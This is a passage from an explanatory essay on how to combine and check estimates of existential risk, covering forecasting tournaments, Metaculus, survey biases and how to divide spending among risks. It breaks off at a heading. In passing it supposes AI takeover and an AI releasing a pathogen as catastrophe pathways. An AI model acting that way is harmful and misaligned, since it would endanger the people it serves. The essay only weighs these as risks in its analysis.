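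The example so far assumes that a ruler has no effect on whether the collapse is permanent. But an entrenched ruler might prevent recovery. Suppose 80% of lock-ins after a collapse make it permanent, and the overall chance of a permanent collapse is still 4.5%. The chance of both is now 3% × 80%, or 2.4%, and the total falls to

7.25% + 4.5% − 2.4% = 9.35%

It falls because more of the permanent collapses now happen under a locked-in ruler, in futures that already count as catastrophes. Permanent collapse without lock-in happens in 2.1% of futures, down from 3.6%, and makes up 17.5% of all collapses without lock-in.

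An estimator who still believed that 30% of those collapses were permanent would have to raise the overall chance of a permanent collapse from 4.5% to 6%, made up of 2.4% with lock-in and 3.6% without it. The total would again be 10.85% (7.25% + 6% − 2.4%), because a ruler who makes a collapse permanent does not add to the total if the rule was already permanent. The estimator therefore needs to decide whether the original 4.5% allowed for the effect of rulers.

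### Running the loop through time

The figures of 20% and 5% do not show how much preventing a collapse would help, because authoritarian governments that could still lose power might cause some of the collapses and also be more likely to become permanent. To allow for this, the next table divides the process into three periods and assumes a 20% chance that such governments dominate the world in the first.

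| Governments in the first period | Collapse in the second | Lock-in in the third, after a collapse | Lock-in in the third, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly authoritarian but removable (20%) | 35% | 36% | 16% |
| Mostly free (80%) | 10% | 6% | 3% |

These numbers average to the ones in the original example. Collapse has a 15% chance, and lock-in has a 20% chance after a collapse and about a 5% chance without one. If somebody prevented every collapse, the estimator might expect the probability of lock-in to fall from 7.25% to 5%. But a fifth of futures would still have authoritarian governments, so the table gives 20% × 16% + 80% × 3%, or 5.6%. About a quarter of the apparent benefit disappears, because those governments were partly responsible for both outcomes.

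The table also shows where the loop adds to the total. Authoritarian rule that can still be removed makes epistemic collapse more likely, and collapse then makes permanent authoritarian rule more likely.

### One catastrophe, two, or a risk factor and an outcome?

Epistemic collapse is usually best treated as a risk factor, and lock-in as an outcome. In most of the mechanisms above, a temporary loss of shared facts helps somebody gain power or prevents others from stopping them. In the first version of the example, 70% of collapses are temporary, and these add to the total only by making lock-in more likely. The estimator should include that effect in the probability of lock-in and leave temporary collapse off the list of catastrophes.

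If a permanent ruler maintains a permanent epistemic collapse, the two are a single catastrophe. That future belongs under lock-in, even if the collapse came first, because imposing a false account is one of the ways the ruler stays in power. Listing "permanent dictatorship" and "permanent loss of truth" separately would count it twice.

A permanent collapse without a ruler needs its own entry, because the total would otherwise leave it out. In the example this entry is 3.6%, which added to 7.25% for lock-in makes a total of 10.85%. It is also the entry with the least support. The theories of accumulating harm explain how a society could lose its ability to correct errors, but they offer little explanation of why no later generation would recover it. The most plausible reason is permanent dependence on AI, and some of those futures may already be counted under gradual disempowerment or AI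 takeover. An estimator who thought that only 5% of collapses without a ruler would be permanent would reduce the entry to 0.6% and the total to 7.85%.

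## Collect the estimates and test whether the parts fit the whole

An estimator who wants other people's judgements has to turn the definitions and the model into questions, and can safely combine the answers only if the questions match.

### Ask matching questions

Every question should use the same definition of catastrophe, the same deadline and the same assumption about future efforts to prevent one. The same people should answer all of them, giving:

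- the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause
- the chance of a catastrophe from each source, and from anything not on the list
- the chance that both catastrophes happen, for the most important pairs
- the chance of each catastrophe with and without a shared condition, such as a great-power war

The total needs its own question. If the estimator gets it by adding up the parts, it can't reveal a mistake in them.

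Suppose someone gives 10% for AI, 5% for engineered pandemics, 2% for everything else and 14% for the total. The parts add up to 17%, so overlaps have to remove three percentage points, which looks reasonable until the same person gives a 1% chance that AI and a pandemic both cause catastrophes. The chance of at least one of those two is then 10% + 5% − 1%, or 14%. That equals the total, leaving no chance of a catastrophe from "everything else" alone. Few people would believe that, so this person probably needs to raise the total to nearly 16% or lower one of the parts.

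An estimator can avoid joint questions by asking which source will cause the first catastrophe, since those answers should add up to the total.

The questions should also use one format, because people give very different estimates in percentages and in odds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but another commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates greatly.

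People can answer only a limited number of questions well. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought that the 59 questions in the Institute's 2022 tournament had spread the discussion too thinly. It is better to ask only the conditional questions that matter most. To find such questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk.

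### Metaculus's conditional questions

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), on the forecasting website Metaculus, divides the estimation of catastrophic risks into stages. Forecasters first estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. Next, they estimate the chance that a particular source would be the cause if this happened. Finally, they estimate the chance that a catastrophe from that source would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the three answers gives the risk of near-extinction from that source.

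The table shows some answers from 2025. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the chance that a catastrophe comes from that source and kills at least 95% of people.

| Source | Chance that it causes the catastrophe | Chance that such a catastrophe kills at least 95% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 22.8% | 8% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 48% | 1.0% |

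On these figures from Metaculus, nanotechnology is about as likely as nuclear war to cause near-extinction, although it causes far fewer catastrophes.

If every catastrophe has exactly one cause, the answers about causes should add up to 100%. At one point the answers for Metaculus's seven categories added up to 132%. Forecasters can answer one question and skip the others, and the site doesn't require the answers to total 100%. A catastrophe with two causes might also count under both. Scaling all seven answers down to total 100% would reduce AI's share from 34% to 26%. If the chance of any catastrophe were 20%, AI's contribution would fall from 6.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

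The total can also go out of date. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the developer of the series, lists the risks as they stood in September 2023. It gives AI a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction by 2100, but puts the total for all sources at about 1.9% if they are independent. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The developer had updated the parts and apparently left the total from an earlier version. The updated parts give a total of 3.65%.

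The parts and the total can also disagree because the forecasts were pooled in different ways. The developer's figures for catastrophes of any severity add up to 12.7%, while Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023 that the total on Metaculus was 38%. The developer gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and the 38% was probably Metaculus's public figure, which does not use those weights.

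### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. They forecast individually, then discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent dictatorship, so the tournament did not measure total existential risk.

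Nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so for questions about dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. These incentives encourage careful thought, but participants can predict one another's forecasts accurately even if those forecasts are wrong.

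Hadshar and the Institute give these medians for the superforecasters:

| Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The sum is 88% of the separate total for catastrophe but only 47% of the one for extinction.

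The experts' median totals were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8%. These two add up to the full 20%, which leaves nothing for pandemics. For extinction, AI experts gave AI 3%, nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55% and pandemic experts gave pathogens 1.01%. These add up to 4.56%, about three-quarters of the 6% total.

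### Why the parts and the total differ

Medians need not add up even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. In this invented example, no two catastrophes can both happen:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Second | 1% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 6% | 8% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The medians for the three sources add up to 3%, although everyone's total is 8%. Averages do not have this problem. Each source's average is 2.67%, and the three add up to 8%.

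Tournament data suggest that this explains much of the gap for extinction. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) converts participants' forecasts to annual risks. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to about 50% of the median total risk, while the averages add up to about 90% of the average total risk. Pathogens, which these figures leave out, might account for some or all of the remaining 10%.

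But averages depend heavily on a few very high estimates. The average total is almost six times the median, so a close match between averages does not show that most participants were consistent.

Some of the gap may come from sources that were not on the list. The tournament had no extinction questions about nanotechnology, for example, or about dangers nobody has thought of, but participants may have included these in the total. The published figures can't show how much these sources added, because no question asked about all the unlisted sources together.

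Williams explains that the organisers also asked about pathogens separately, only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they feared a discussion might spread dangerous ideas. Only 73 superforecasters and seven pandemic experts completed the later survey. The separate surveys can't explain much of the superforecasters' gap for extinction. Even if their estimate for pathogens were ten times higher, the sum would rise only from 0.47% to 0.58%. The surveys could explain their gap for catastrophe, which is just over one percentage point.

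The experts' total and their figures for each source also come from different groups. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the research, says that the 6% total covers all the experts in the project. The figures for each source come only from that field's specialists. AI experts might give AI a higher risk than the other experts do, so the parts and the total may reflect different views.

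To find out whether individuals were inconsistent, an estimator would have to compare each person's estimates of the parts with their total. The individual forecasts from the main tournament are public, so this is possible for every source except pathogens. There is some indirect evidence of inconsistency. Williams reports that experts gave much higher overall risks from pathogens than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological weapons. One or both groups may have failed to connect the overall risk with the ways it could arise. The experts may also have had other pathways in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen.

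### Pool people's totals, not just their parts

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This does not show that the catastrophes tend to occur together, because some people may be more pessimistic about everything. Others may have a reason that applies to every source of risk, such as a belief that governments respond badly to emergencies. An estimator could test for this by asking everyone to suppose that governments respond well. If the estimates then move much closer together, the disagreement was largely about governments.

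As with Froolow's survey, it matters whether the estimator keeps each person's answers together. It is safer to calculate each person's total and then pool the totals, because mixing one person's estimate for AI with another's for pandemics hides how much people disagree about the total.

Estimates from people with similar views also provide less evidence than the same number of independent estimates. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have discussed existential risk with one another for years, so their estimates may share mistakes.

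The tournament has not settled whose estimates are more accurate. The superforecasters who were best at reciprocal scoring gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the risk of extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. But superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known well.

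By 2025 the outcomes of 38 short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that people who were more accurate on these questions did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a reason to pool many people's forecasts, although nobody knows whether pooling works as well for extinction by 2100.

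### How the list affects the answers

People's estimates also depend on how they divide up the possibilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed support theory in 1994 to explain this. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, and a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. In one of their experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other students made separate estimates for the same deaths split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%.

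People also tend to overlook anything missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had six specific categories and one for "all other problems", to which people assigned 7.8% of failures. Another group saw the diagram without three of the specific categories. The problems in those categories now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

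A list that divides AI into five pathways but has one line for nuclear war may therefore make AI look more dangerous. A short list with a vague remainder may make the total too low. These experiments were about everyday events, so an estimator can't use them to work out how large the effect is for existential risks.

Under support theory, we would expect the estimates for individual risks in the 2022 tournament to add up to more than the estimate for total risk. The superforecasters' estimates added up to less, but this isn't good evidence against the theory, because the medians for individual risks need not add up to the median for the total, and the list of risks was incomplete.

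An older survey has a similar gap. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The estimates for particular sources were:

| Source | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% |
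| Nuclear war | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

These add up to 17.6%, but that counts nuclear war twice, because "all wars" already includes it. Counting it once gives 16.6%, which is further from 19%. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for extinction. Someone who gave both estimates would have to believe that any AI disaster that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone.

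In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The 75 respondents divided the probability among five scenarios, including war, misuse and a takeover by a superintelligent system, and a category for anything else. No scenario was a clear favourite, and the last category received a substantial share. A model of AI risk with only one of these scenarios would therefore have left out most of what worried the respondents. The survey can't provide the total risk from AI by itself, because the respondents were assuming that a catastrophe had happened.

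### Forecasts from 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

The Institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by that expert's total. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Calculating each expert's share first avoids adding medians from different people.

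These shares allow a check, though only a rough one because it still combines medians. With rapid progress, the median total of 15% leaves about 5% for other causes, ignoring any overlap. With slow progress, if the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total is about 7% and other causes again contribute about 5%. The experts therefore seem to expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without greatly changing the rest.

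Even the 10% is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without assuming rapid progress. The tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The choice of participants can greatly affect an estimate. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median risk estimate of 25% by 2100 from 59 people at a meeting about existential security. As a commenter noted, people who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to attend such a meeting.

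The Institute's 2026 total does not include dictatorship. In a separate question, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An estimator would still need to ask how likely such regimes are to spread worldwide and become permanent.

### Are the highest estimates inflated?

If someone estimates many risks with random errors, they have probably overestimated the risk they rank highest. This is called the optimizer's curse. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) argues that it could make the largest existential risk estimates far too high.

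In titotal's simulation, a researcher examines 100 threats. The lowest real probability is one in ten million, and threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The researcher's estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The highest estimate is typically about 1%, but that threat's real probability is around one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of 60,000.

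The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. With ten threats instead of 100, the overestimate is by a factor of about 1,000. Reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 makes the overestimate about 100 times smaller. In reply to a commenter who thought the real risks should vary more and the errors less, titotal changed both settings and still found a median overestimate by a factor of more than 100.

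The highest of many uncertain estimates does tend to be too high, but the argument does not establish by how much. In the original simulation, the chance that a given threat has a real probability above 1% is only 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of the 100 threats does is about 1 in 1,000. The assumed distribution therefore almost rules out a large risk before the researcher considers any evidence. titotal acknowledges that this distribution is the most likely weakness in the argument.

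The model also assumes that errors for different threats are unrelated, and titotal thinks including correlations would probably reduce the effect. The model bases the size of the errors on how much individual forecasters disagree, but a pooled estimate may be more accurate than a typical individual's.

Different groups often rank AI near the top, which would be surprising if random errors determined the ranking. titotal replies that an early overestimate could have spread through a small, closely connected community. A commenter objects that the arguments led people from many backgrounds to similar conclusions about AI. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

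Forecasters have not generally overestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is weak evidence about extinction, since someone can underestimate the speed of AI progress and still overestimate the danger.

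Errors of this kind can inflate a total even if nobody picks out the highest risk. Suppose two threats each have a real probability of 0.01%, but one estimate is 100 times too high, at 1%, and the other is 100 times too low, at 0.0001%. The estimates sum to about 1%, 50 times the correct total of 0.02%, because the overestimate adds 0.99 percentage points and the underestimate removes only about 0.01.

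An estimator can see how much this matters by reducing the largest entry and recalculating the total. If Ord's 10% for AI were ten times too high, correcting it would lower the sum of his table from 19% to 10%. Correcting the same error in one of his smallest entries would hardly change the sum.

### Consistency checks

The checks in this table apply to one person's answers. Pooled figures can fail some of them without anyone having made a mistake.

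| Compare | What should be true | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Total and largest part | The total is at least as large | AI 3.39%, total 1.9% |
| Total and sum of all parts | The total is no larger than the sum | Parts add up to 8%, total 10% |
| Shares of a catastrophe with one cause | They add up to 100% | Shares add up to 132% |
| Extinction and catastrophe | Extinction is no more likely | Extinction 3%, catastrophe 2% |
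| Earlier and later deadlines | The later deadline has at least as high a risk | 5% by 2050, 4% by 2100 |
| Two events and both together | Both together is no more likely than either event | AI 10%, pandemic 3%, both 4% |
| Total of zero and its parts | Every part is also zero | Total 0%, nuclear war 0.1% |

Conditional answers need a calculation. After the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who completed a further survey had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Supposing that AGI arrived by 2070, their median was 1%. For someone who gave both answers, the chance of AGI by 2070 could be at most 22.5%, because

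22.5% × 1% = 0.225%

If this person thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by then, those futures alone would contribute a 0.5% risk of extinction, more than twice the estimate for all futures. The AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%, so the same calculation gives a maximum chance of 33% that AGI arrives by then.

When answers fail a check, the estimator should show them to the person who gave them and ask which one to change. Scaling every answer by the same factor would remove the contradiction, but it would also change answers that may have been right.

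The estimator can then test the list by giving different versions to similar groups. One group might see a single line for AI, while another sees separate lines for takeover, misuse and accidents. If the first group gives AI 5% and the second group's answers for the same catastrophes combine to 9%, the estimator should report both figures and explain how the questions differed.

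## Use the total to choose which risks to reduce

Removing a source of risk may not lower the total by that source's share. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If nothing else threatens humanity, eliminating this risk lowers the total by one percentage point. If AI independently has a 99% chance of killing everyone, the total is 99.01%, and eliminating the pandemic risk lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99%, because AI would still kill everyone in 99% of the cases where a fatal pandemic was prevented.

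### The benefit of removing a risk

Removing one of several independent risks lowers the total by that risk's probability multiplied by the chance of avoiding all the others. For example, removing AI from Ord's table would lower the independent total by 9.1 percentage points, a little less than AI's 10% entry. Removing engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8 points, compared with an entry of 3.3%.

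The gap is wider when the risks are larger. If one risk is 90% and another is 10%, the total is 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 81 points, and removing the smaller one lowers it by 1 point, so a risk that is nine times as likely is 81 times as valuable to remove. Removing both lowers the total by 91 points, which is 9 more than the sum of the separate reductions. Those 9 points are the chance that both catastrophes would happen, in which case preventing only one would not save humanity. Ord discusses effects like these in Appendix D of *The Precipice* and notes that they make very little difference when every risk is close to zero.

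Correlation can matter even when the risks are small. Ord argues that strong correlation makes the most probable risks contribute disproportionately to the total. As an extreme example, suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and pandemics have a 3% chance, but a pandemic catastrophe happens only in futures that also have an AI catastrophe. Eliminating only the pandemic risk would leave the total at 10%, while eliminating only the AI risk would lower it to 3%.

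### Spending in proportion to risk

Ord also suggests dividing the world's resources among risks in proportion to their contributions to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. On Ord's estimates, AI should receive about three times as much as engineered pandemics and 100 times as much as nuclear war. The rule applies to everyone's spending combined, so a single donor should give to whatever the rest of the world has neglected. For example, if the world had already spent $90 million on pandemics and $30 million on AI, the next $240 million should go to AI.

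Critics of the book object that Ord does not justify this rule. He credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose article, as far as the critics could establish, states it only as a conjecture. They also doubt that the major risks are equally tractable. For instance, scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and many of the remaining problems are in engineering and policy, while researchers disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

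The rule does follow from a particular assumption about what money achieves. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that each doubling of spending brings about the same benefit. Suppose each doubling also removes the same fraction of any risk. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to

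pᵢ / xᵢ

where pᵢ is the size of the risk and xᵢ is the amount already spent on it. Spending is best when the next dollar would do equally well everywhere, which means that xᵢ must be proportional to pᵢ. This derivation adds up the reductions in separate risks, so it ignores the interactions between them. It also depends heavily on the logarithm. If every dollar spent on a risk achieved as much as the one before, a donor who ignored interactions would give everything to the project with the largest reduction per dollar.

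### The best division when survival is a product

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best division of a budget among independent risks without ignoring the interactions. Humanity has to survive every risk, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one:

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

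Here s is the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, v is the share of the budget spent on it, and a is its "addressability", the amount by which spending the whole budget on the risk would raise that chance. In the model, every dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount.

Because the chances of surviving each risk multiply, a project's value depends on the proportion by which it raises one of them. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%. The 5-point gain increases the overall chance more than the 40-point gain because it multiplies that chance by 2.25 instead of 2.

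The first dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability, s/a. Spending on a risk raises the chance of surviving it, and so raises its ratio. When that ratio reaches the next risk's, further money should be split between the two so that their ratios stay equal. Some risks may get nothing because their ratios are too high.

In an invented example, the chance of survival is 20% for risk A, 40% for risk B and 80% for risk C. Spending the whole budget on one risk could raise its chance of survival by 40 percentage points for A, 40 for B or 10 for C. Dividing each chance by its possible increase gives ratios of 0.5, 1 and 8.

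| Division of the budget | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 20% | 40% | 80% | 6.4% |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 53.3% | 83.3% | 14.8% |
| Everything to A | 60% | 40% | 80% | 19.2% |
| Three-quarters to A, a quarter to B | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20.0% |

The last row is the best possible division. Equal thirds does worse than giving everything to A.

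### How people divided the money

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths tested whether people's intuitions lead them to the best division of money. They asked American volunteers to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, and to divide $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. They prepared 120 problems and gave each person six. Across three versions of the experiment, 2,072 people finished and passed an attention check.

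In the first version, 783 people saw how much the whole budget would reduce the probability of each disaster. They divided the money more evenly than they should have. On a measure that runs from 0, when one project gets everything, to about 1.1, when all three get the same, the best divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Part of this gap may come from averaging, because the comparison seems to use the mean division for each problem. If one person gives everything to A and another gives everything to B, their mean is an even split that neither chose.

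Participants also gave too little weight to how likely humanity already was to survive each risk. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the participants' choices and then to the best choices. Participants gave addressability about 80% of the weight it had in the best choices, but gave survival probability only about 27%. They mostly noticed where money would have a large effect, but often neglected the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

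One of the other two versions, completed by 797 people, gave the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other, completed by 492, also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is almost the information the optimal rule requires. Neither change improved people's choices. The factors seem to have confused many people, since 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about 34% in each of the others.

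Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce total risk, so that nobody has to work out in their head how the projects combine. They did not test this proposal, and their participants were members of the public, so policymakers might choose differently. They also acknowledge that in reality additional spending usually achieves less and less.

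### Does this matter when risks are small?

When Elga shared the study on the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo objected that its examples were far more dangerous than the real world. In one example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity with a 0.08% chance of survival. Grilo argued that when every risk is 10% or less, the reductions in the separate risks almost add up to the reduction in the total, so a donor can look for the largest reduction per dollar, allowing for diminishing returns.

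Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk. If it has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement to the first does 10% more good than an equal improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, improving it does about 24% more good.

On Ord's estimates, lowering the risk from AI by one percentage point would do about 7% more good than lowering the risk from engineered pandemics by the same amount. This difference hardly matters, because Ord's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three and nobody knows precisely what a project would achieve. But if AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, as Shlegeris estimated in 2020, lowering the risk from AI by one point would do almost twice as much good as lowering the risk from pandemics by one point. People with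 very high estimates for AI therefore have an additional reason to concentrate on it, as long as they think the risk can be reduced.

### Dangers in later centuries

Preventing a catastrophe this century saves less if another is likely to follow in the next. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this point to criticise an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce biological risk by 1% of its present level. They assumed that, barring a catastrophe, humanity would have a population of 10 billion for a million years, and found that the programme could cost very little per year of life saved.

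Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life, assuming that the total risk is 20% in every century. Humanity could then expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would save far less than a million years. The table gives the results for three estimates of biological risk.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, if the programme works only this century |
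|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity usually costs less than that per year of life saved on the original estimates, but never does in the last column.

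Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* extends the argument to work that reduces every risk at once. If each century of human life has the same value and the risk per century never changes, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first reduction is ten times as large in percentage points, but it protects a future that will probably be only about a tenth as long. People who argue that existential risk is very high may therefore weaken their case for reducing it.

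This changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and then falls to 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gives humanity an extra 2% chance of surviving it. There is an 80% chance of surviving the next century too, after which humanity can expect about 1,000 more. The benefit is

2% × 80% × 1,000 = 16 centuries

If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries instead of two, the benefit would be only about 0.4 centuries.

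Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and so soon. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benevolent superintelligent AI that permanently controls other dangers. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of a very long future can be enough. For example, a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries would alone make the same reduction worth about 160 centuries. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

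Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that nobody should give such a scenario a 1% chance without good evidence, because anyone can invent futures with enormous stakes. Thorstad's example is a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures everybody for a very long time. The optimistic scenario requires risk to be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and then stay low for perhaps a million years. Yetter-Chappell replies that the 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the optimistic scenario is much more credible than Carol's dictatorship. They mainly disagree about how likely a lasting fall in risk is, which can't be determined from a total for this century.

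The forum post *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025) adds that estimates of the future's value might also leave out factors that would raise them, and that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for those. A commenter on the post applied the point about other dangers to asteroid monitoring. If AI is likely to destroy humanity within a few decades, a telescope that finds dangerous asteroids will protect people only until then.

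Thorstad's argument matters most to people choosing between reducing existential risks and working on other causes, such as global health. It has less effect on the choice between two existential risks, because later dangers shorten the future equally whichever catastrophe people prevent this century. But it is a reason to prefer measures that will still reduce risk in later centuries, such as a durable treaty, to those that work only once.

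### Acting on a common cause

When risks share a cause, reducing that cause can do more good than working on any one of the risks. In the earlier example, hostility between great powers had a 20% chance of making the world generally dangerous. AI and engineered pandemics each had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in that bad world and 2.5% in the ordinary one.

| Measure | Total risk afterwards | Reduction in points |
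|---|---|---|
| None | 16.75% | 0 |
| Halve the risk from AI in both worlds | 13.4% | 3.4 |
| Halve the chance of the bad world | 10.8% | 5.9 |
| Eliminate the risk from AI in both worlds | 10.0% | 6.75 |

Halving the chance of a bad world does almost as much good as eliminating the risk from AI, although a list of risks sorted by source would have no entry for the bad world. Halving the chance of great-power hostility through diplomacy might be far harder than halving the risk from AI, so a donor would need to compare the cost of each measure before choosing between them. The benefits also overlap, so after somebody has halved the chance of the bad world, eliminating the risk from AI lowers the total by 4.6 points instead of 6.75.

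In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim proposes another common cause, the growing dependence of technologies on one another. Companies save money by using the most efficient supplier, so many can come to depend on the same one without realising it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut down. Modern farms rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and may lose the ability to work without them.

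A car shortage is far from the end of civilisation, and Manheim's claim that this fragility will eventually make collapse almost certain rests on several assumptions. One is that people will keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture. But even a weaker version of the argument supports investing in backups. Companies have too little reason to pay for them, because each considers its own losses and not the harm its failure would do to everyone else. A food supply that could run without the internet might help people survive a cyberattack, a pandemic or a war.

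### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

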